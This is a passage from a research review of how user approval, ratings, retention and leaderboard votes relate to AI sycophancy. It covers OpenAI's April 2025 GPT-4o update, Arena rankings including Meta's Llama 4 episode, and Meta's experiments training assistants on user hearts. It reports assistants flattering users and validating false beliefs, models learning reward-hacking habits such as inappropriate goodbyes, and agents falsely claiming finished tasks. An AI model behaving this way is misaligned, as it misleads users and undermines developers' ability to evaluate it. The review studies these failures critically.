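Naveed and Fain's accuracy figures come from factual questions and a simulated user, while their satisfaction scores come from people discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree. The results therefore don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version also had instructions to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. Users may have disliked its manner, and might have accepted the same disagreement from a warmer assistant.

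Users' confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. This drop could be a benefit if the users had been overconfident, but the study had no way to measure whether they were.

The email results are also evidence against the simple view that sycophancy pleases users and ruins their work. People who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but their final emails were not detectably better. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, the two groups differed by 0.03 points (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18). Emails improved by only 0.30 points on average, so a difference half that size could have gone unnoticed. The tasks, which were complaining about the wrong headphones or a noisy neighbour, may also have been too easy for honest feedback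 to matter much. An AI model graded the emails, and it may have missed improvements that a person would notice.

### When users notice

Ratings can match accuracy when the sycophancy is obvious. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half were given standard ChatGPT and half a version instructed to agree with their guesses. They had to consult the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. 47 of the 50 people with the standard version used it and followed its answers for all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

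This is evidence about behaviour, since people could stop using the chatbot. Sixteen people followed the sycophantic version throughout without ever seeing the correct answers, and 15 of them still distrusted it, saying its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

However, Carro excluded 70 other participants, some because they had ignored instructions and some because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Only the group using that chatbot could lose people to the malfunction, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable. She also says the sycophancy was highly exaggerated. A developer's training process would be unlikely to produce flattery so crude that it drives users away.

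Agreement may win more trust when it is less obvious. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separately varied whether an assistant complimented users and whether it shifted its position towards theirs. Shifting position made people trust a complimentary assistant less and find it less authentic, but made them trust a neutral-toned assistant more. Users may see compliments as a sign of insincerity but take quiet agreement as a sign that they were right.

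Reactions also depend on what people want from the conversation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found that ChatGPT's flattery irritated some Reddit users, while others, some of them isolated or dealing with trauma, sought its affirmation.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment that is the clearest case of users failing to notice a harmful assistant. The researchers asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that supported their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. They varied the order and which chatbot was paired with which program, and gave each student 10 to 15 minutes per program.

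With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement. With the sycophantic one they achieved 4.8%, statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. The students could measure their program's performance as they worked, but they couldn't know how much better it could have been.

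The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference in improvement, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller than 44 points. The design also favoured a large difference. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the students' mistakes and passed them to both chatbots. An ordinary assistant would not have that help and would probably correct fewer mistakes. With 24 students, the study could also have missed small differences in ratings.

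Sycophancy didn't raise the students' approval in this experiment, so training on their ratings would not have favoured it, but would not have corrected it either.

### Feeling faster with AI

Users can also misjudge an assistant that isn't flattering them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues from the AI evaluation organisation METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each of 246 real tasks whether the programmer could use AI tools.

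The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer on average when they could use AI. The measured times came mostly from the programmers' own records of each task, so their overall estimate contradicted what they had recorded.

Programmers who rated these tools by how much time they thought they had saved would have rated them too highly. Perceived speed isn't the same as approval, though, and people may reasonably like a tool that makes work slower but less tiring. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that the slowdown holds in other settings or with later models. The programmers knew their projects unusually well, and most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

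A second trial by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

These estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but says the trial is only very weak evidence of how much. If METR is right about the speed-up, programmers' enthusiasm had become a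 better guide to whether AI helped them, though not necessarily to how much.

Self-reports still seem to overstate how much AI helps. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR was able to inspect public work by two of the seven people who gave the highest estimates of value, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

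METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR knows of no other study that compares programmers' estimates with measured times for the same people, so how far users misjudge current tools is unknown.

### From experiments to training

In most of these experiments, researchers made an assistant sycophantic by telling it to be. The experiments therefore help estimate the effects of flattery, but not how much flattery a particular training process would add.

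These experiments also provide little evidence about whether users would come back. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants a bonus to complete all 12 conversations, so we can't tell from attendance which assistant people would have returned to on their own. Conversations in the other experiments mostly lasted less than half an hour, too short for someone to follow bad advice and regret it.

Developers might reward sycophancy less if they asked users which advice was most useful rather than which assistant they would rather continue with, because people who chose the sycophantic assistant didn't say its advice was more useful. But the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated a chatbot that helped them and one that didn't as equally helpful. Asking about usefulness can separate useful advice from pleasant conversation only if users can judge what was useful.

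## Records from deployed assistants

Records from real products can show how much flattery results from training and how people rate it outside a study. But developers usually change several things at once, and users choose their own questions, so causes are harder to establish than in an experiment.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, in about a year. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into a single model. According to OpenAI, the April 2025 changes included more recent data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

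OpenAI had a reasonable case for using the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for each unit of flattery, and users' ratings add 2. If the main signal makes up 80% of the reward and the ratings 20%, each unit of flattery lowers the reward by 0.4 points, so training discourages it. If other changes in the same update shift the weights to 60% and 40%, each unit raises the reward by 0.2 points, so training encourages it. An engineer who had tested the ratings at 20% would not have found the problem.

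OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part", that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported more directly that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes training the same model with and without the ratings, which would test their effect. The episode is good evidence that an update trained partly on approval became sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the ratings alone would have made it so.

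Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

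The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI noticed the problem, but the company gave their judgement less weight than the metrics.

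OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not help much, because participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial still found the sycophantic assistant more helpful after three weeks. OpenAI made more useful promises in its longer statement of 2 May. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases, sometimes let volunteers try new versions early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

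### Why retention gave no warning

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, which OpenAI's staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. The newspaper gives no figures, so the effect on retention may have been small.

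Retention records what people do instead of what they say, but it is a useful check on approval only if flattery affects it differently than real improvement does. Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80% chance that a new version is better for users and a 20% chance that it is merely more flattering. If 90% of better versions raise retention and only 30% of flattering ones do, a rise should make the manager 92% sure that the version is better. If flattering versions raise retention just as often as better ones, a rise should leave the manager 80% sure.

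An A/B test also compares a new version only with the one before it. If each version is slightly more flattering than the last, and users like it slightly better, every test will look like progress. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about unearned praise as soon as HH was public. The complaints are consistent with the A/B test, because average approval can rise while a minority becomes angry. People who post about a chatbot may also be unusually alert to flattery.

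Hill and Valentino-DeVries found almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of these people ended up in hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases, and a list of cases can't show how many crises would have happened anyway. The reporters also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people use it more, but even then, heavy use is poor evidence that the assistant is helping.

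OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. It was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it, or roughly 100,000 people a day by Fortune's (2026) estimate, and some of them protested. The protests show that a small group was strongly attached to the model, but not that it was bad for them or that most users missed it.

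### How users rate misleading conversations

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has more systematic evidence on what users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might agree that government agents are following the user, call the user's partner a narcissist, or write all of the user's romantic messages for them to send word for word.

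To estimate how common such conversations are, the researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

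The evidence on approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Higher |
| Potential to distort value judgements | Higher |
| Potential to distort actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
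| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted value judgement | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

The low ratings in the last two rows partly follow from how the researchers defined these cases. The signs they looked for often included regret, such as a user saying that a message the assistant had written "wasn't me", and someone who has just typed that is likely to click thumbs-down. These rows therefore don't establish that ratings eventually correct themselves once advice turns out badly. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and had no reason to complain. Ratings can help a developer find harm that users recognise, but they may be higher for harmful responses when users don't know they are mistaken.

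Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response to the same message. Suppose people who want validation click thumbs-up 80% of the time whatever the assistant does, and everyone else does so 60% of the time. If validation-seekers make up 70% of the misleading conversations and 20% of the others, the misleading ones will get 74% thumbs-up and the others 64%, even though no user was more likely to approve of a misleading response. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between subjects alone don't explain it, but people who talk about the same subject can still want different things. The randomised experiments are better evidence that validation itself raises approval.

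The classifications are also approximate. Claude's labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. If a person labeled a conversation mild and Claude labeled it moderate, they would agree by this standard, even though only Claude's label would put the conversation in the group that the researchers compared with the average.

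A developer who watched only the overall share of thumbs-up would probably miss the problem. If 2% of rated conversations were misleading, and those conversations got a thumbs-up 5 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall share would rise by 0.1 percentage points. But training can use each rating separately, so the model may learn what kind of response to give to a user who asks for reassurance.

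Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour misleading responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to produce such responses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt didn't make misleading responses much more or less common. The reward model therefore didn't favour them as strongly as raw user ratings would suggest, but it didn't select against them either. Full training can push a model much further towards high-scoring responses than choosing among 32 answers can, so the test doesn't rule out that training would make misleading responses more common.

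Among the rated conversations, the share with misleading potential rose over the year and increased sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Perhaps fewer people reported basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. The ratings a developer collects can therefore change even if users' opinions of each kind of response stay the same.

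### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Public votes avoid some of the problems with thumbs ratings because each voter compares two answers to the same prompt. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a model's reputation can't influence the vote because its name appears only afterwards. It also argues that people's standards have risen over time. That could lower an unchanged model's thumbs-up rate, but it needn't affect a choice between two answers.

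Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena fits a rating for each model that takes its opponents' strength into account. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The formula is the same one that links rewards to choices in RLHF, but on a different scale. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their decisive contests, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. The formula can also compare two models that have never met, through opponents they share.

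Ranking models by user votes works best if voters keep asking similar questions, but their questions have changed. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. A retired model keeps the results it got on the old questions, even if it would do better on the new ones. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models and retired one halfway through, the order of the other three changed too.

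### Style and length

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as what it contains. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. They added style differences to the rating formula to estimate how style related to winning after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for other formatting. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. The increase in odds fell to 11% when the researchers also adjusted for length and language, because long answers tend to have more bold text. Longer answers had 8% higher odds of winning, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds.

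Even these modest effects can change a model's rank substantially when many models have similar ratings. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's own site in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th by raw votes and first after the site adjusted for style.

The evidence doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with a broad index of ability from the research group Epoch AI, using the 38 models that appeared in both. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, compared with 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. Headings and bold text may make a good answer easier to use, and adjusting for them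 would then remove part of the answer's quality from the ranking. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same content in different formats.

A correlation of 0.72 is much higher than most correlations between satisfaction and quality. At that level, if we picked two models at random, the one with the higher raw rating would also score higher on the index about 76% of the time, compared with 57% for products on Amazon. Votes would probably be a weaker guide for a developer choosing between a few similar versions before a release.

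Length and ability can also be hard to separate. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller set of votes in which the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive contests. Across ten models, ratings correlated at 0.73 with progress on standard tests and at 0.78 with typical answer length. Ten models are too few for these correlations to show whether voters were rewarding better answers or longer ones.

### Llama 4 and private testing

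In April 2025 Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, but visitors had voted on an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to them. The site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to add the public version and update their rules, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported.

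By November 2026 the public version of Maverick ranked 260th of 427 models. Newer models account for much of that drop, but Maverick also ranked below a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the public model would probably not have come close to second place in 2025.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. The site didn't require developers to publish every score, so a developer could try many versions and reveal only the best. This can raise a published score through luck, and it can also help the developer find a version that voters really prefer.

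Singh and colleagues measured the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, and this noise is what makes choosing the higher score unfair. With 27 identical copies and margins of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

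More votes reduce this advantage. LMArena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as people voted on the released model. It also criticised a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains, because the size of the gain depended on how much variation they assumed between versions. The paper describes that simulation inconsistently. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, although testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena has the better argument about luck, provided that enough people vote again after the release.

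When a developer releases the version that voters prefer, new votes don't remove the advantage of that choice. LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. It is, if voters prefer answers that are better for them. But if they also prefer flattery or long answers, a developer that tries 27 versions is more likely to find one that rates well because of it, and further votes will confirm the high rating.

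Singh and colleagues also showed that training on Arena data can improve a model's results on similar questions without improving it more generally. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The scores of these two versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5% and 65.9%, a slight drop.

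LMArena replied that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment didn't show that real voters would like the trained model more. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for a model trained to do well on such prompts.

LMArena and the researchers disagree less than it seems about how much of the site's data open models received. LMArena said the paper put their share at only 8.8%, when it was really 40.9%. The paper's figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that release their weights but not everything else, for a total of 38.6%. Both sides had reasons to choose the most favourable description, since most of the researchers worked for or with Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending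 its own product.

The operators have since fixed some of the problems. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), they began giving more weight to rarely sampled models in July 2025. That September they started removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns and marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough votes after release. In May 2026 they corrected for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left in one type of vote.

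Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also addresses what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a public score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if it finds that the released model differs. But developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time.

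### The rankings in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Arena had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for everyday text conversations. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, according to Arena (2026). Anthropic and Meta held most of the other places in the top 15, and OpenAI had none.

These positions exaggerate the differences. The model in 15th place had a rating of 1,493, so Gemini 4 Carbon should beat it only about 55% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502 points, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the site since February. Voters may see little difference because older models already answer most everyday questions well. If the newer model's advantage is in work that takes hours, a visitor who reads two short answers can't see it.

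On Arena, a version of ChatGPT-4o dated 26 March 2025 ranked 101st, above GPT-5 on its high setting at 113th. At about the time of that version, OpenAI released the one that it later restored after the HH episode. Voters therefore ranked a model from the period that Altman had called too sycophantic above its less validating successor. They may have preferred it for other reasons, and a gap of twelve places can be only a few points, but the result is a reason not to treat Arena's ranking as a measure of how much each model helps people.

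In June 2026 Arena added a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The ranking uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes, ask it to try again or express disapproval. A download is better evidence than a vote that someone found the work useful, though people can download a report without noticing its mistakes. In October Arena introduced a separate index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. An agent that wins users' approval by pretending to have finished could still score badly on this index.

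### What developers say they do with feedback

In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, wrote that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in the later stages of training, alongside synthetic examples generated from written principles for model behavior. They warned that training reward models on users' ratings could create bad incentives, and that most preference data captures what people want in the moment.

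Votes on public sites can reach developers too. Under its 2026 policy, Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. On its help page, Arena also tells visitors that their votes can influence "which models move forward", so the votes can help decide which models get released.

OpenAI also still tracks retention. Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries in late 2025 that people returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people were also more likely to return to HH. OpenAI doesn't say in any of these statements how much weight it gives approval relative to accuracy or safety, so outsiders can't calculate how much the training would reward flattery. A better sign that OpenAI had changed its process would be a version that did well in A/B tests but that the company refused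 to release because of how it behaved.

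## Live trials of training on user reactions

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published a comparison of the same assistant, Meta AI, trained with and without a reward for users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first checked whether users' reactions predicted who would keep using the assistant. They then trained three versions, varying only how much they rewarded one reaction, a heart, and tested them on randomly chosen users.

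### Reactions and retention

Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. They adjusted for differences such as how many prompts each user sent on the first day.

| Reaction given 10 percentage points more often | Change in the odds of staying | Chance of staying, if otherwise 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | +8% | 21.3% |
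| Thumbs-up | +5% | 20.8% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% | 18.9% |

The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. A 20% chance of staying means odds of 0.25. Raising those odds by 5% gives 0.2625, or a chance of about 20.8%.

These differences are small, and ten percentage points is a very large gap in how often people react, since users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. If the researchers measured hearts per message, a user ten points above average gives a heart to about one message in ten, compared with the average of one in a thousand.

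The results are also correlations across users, like most of the findings on ordinary customers. Someone who is already enthusiastic about chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often whatever the assistant writes.

Reactions also seem to predict retention only weakly in other AI tools. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of its reports, and clicks on links to papers were better than those ratings at predicting whether users returned. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 between how positive programmers' messages to a coding tool were and whether the programmers came back. The Dutch customer survey found a similarly weak link between customers' satisfaction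 and whether they stayed.

### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. The model scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

They also used it to score ten versions of Meta's assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would let Meta forecast fairly well whether a new version will get more hearts.

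This result shows that the reward model can predict hearts, but not that it can predict benefit to users. The model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They recommend using it to screen new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so the 0.95 correlation applies to models that were not trained to raise the score.

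### Training on hearts

For the training experiment, Han and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
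|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million user prompts. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for the 28% increase and 1% to 19% for the 9.7% increase. The researchers calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many prompts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The 28% increase is too large for this to matter much, but the 9.7% increase could be due to chance.

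Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Under the rule that links rewards to choices, annotators would prefer the version with no heart reward to the one with the middle weight on hearts about 52% of the time, and to the one with the most weight about 56% of the time. These losses are modest, and they are a reward model's predictions of annotators' preferences, since nobody measured whether users were worse off.

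The heart model still predicted hearts reasonably well after training. Its average score rose by 18% for the middle version and 33% for the most heavily trained one, both within the margins of error of the actual increases in hearts. But the relationship between hearts and helpfulness changed. The researchers had generally found the two to be positively correlated, yet training for more hearts made the assistant less helpful by their measure.

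This looks like the surrogate paradox, but helpfulness may have fallen only because it counted for less in training, which would be less troubling. Adding a reward for hearts reduced the weight on helpfulness from 70% of the total to 54% in the most heavily trained version. If Meta had instead added a harmless goal with the same weight, helpfulness might have fallen as much. Training a fourth version on such a goal would show how much of the loss came from rewarding hearts.

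The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention, but they don't report whether the versions that got more hearts kept more users. Any effect through hearts alone would probably be too small to detect. A 28% increase raises the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. If the correlation between hearts and retention across users were entirely causal, and the researchers measured hearts per message, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The change in tone that earned the hearts could have a larger effect on retention, in either direction.

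### How the farewell habit arose

Users often give a heart when a conversation is ending. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Suppose a user thanks the assistant for helping with a job application, then gives a heart to its goodbye. She may be grateful for the help, but the training data records the heart as a reaction to the goodbye. The reward model learns to score goodbyes highly, so the assistant can get a high score by saying goodbye without having helped anyone.

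The figures count every message containing "bye", so they include some appropriate farewells, but others were clearly inappropriate. One response that the heart model scored highly answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward.

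Farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" earn twice as many hearts as average, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Responses didn't get longer, so length doesn't explain it.

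Engineers can easily notice an assistant that keeps saying goodbye, but removing the goodbyes would leave most of the training's effect in place. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness. That could stop badly timed goodbyes, but it would not prevent flattery that annotators also like.

### Fifteen versions trained for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of live tests by a second Meta team. The team developed 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, aiming to increase engagement. It measured both the breadth and the depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and depth is how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. Meta released versions 8 to 15 to the public and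 compared each with the version before it.

The team also used a reward model to compare each version's responses with the previous version's. The win rate is how often the reward model rated the new response better. The team calculated it separately for users' conversations and for conversations with Meta's testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
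|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Most versions raised engagement. Breadth and depth each had a statistically significant increase in five of the eight versions. Some of the gain came from new features rather than from training on preferences. In a separate test, letting characters generate images raised breadth by 1.7%, which could account for the whole increase in version 9.

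Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations, but people didn't use it more regularly, and those who did use it used it slightly less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model could no longer score reliably.

The paper doesn't state outright which reward was used for version 12. It says that a model of annotators' preferences generally guided the reinforcement learning, and that annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. The 70.7% win rate comes from that model, so it doesn't measure predicted thumbs-ups. But the paper also describes predictions of users' reactions as auxiliary rewards, and cites version 12's failure as a reason to keep them out of reinforcement learning. Version 12 therefore probably learned mainly from annotators' preferences, perhaps with some predicted user reactions added. Its failure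 is good evidence that a developer can over-optimize against a reward model, but weak evidence about thumbs-ups in particular.

After this failure, the team adopted a working limit of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest increase in breadth of all. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The correlation between the win rate on users' conversations and the change in breadth is about 0.50 across all eight versions and 0.85 without version 12. Higher win rates seem to have been a good sign up to some point, but one failure isn't enough to locate that point.

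The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning. It was 27 percentage points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. A model that does much better on one set of conversations than on another may have learned habits that suit only the first. Nie and colleagues recommend watching this gap too.

### Meta's reasons for not training directly on thumbs-ups

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions. They found that predictions of thumbs-ups, and of whether a user would continue the conversation, agreed fairly well with annotators' preferences. However, they give four reasons not to use such predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning:

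- Users often give no reaction to a useful clarifying question, then give a thumbs-up to the final answer. The reward model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. This is the same bias that produced the farewells in the other Meta experiment.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict reactions by recognising the use, but this doesn't help it choose between two responses to the same prompt.
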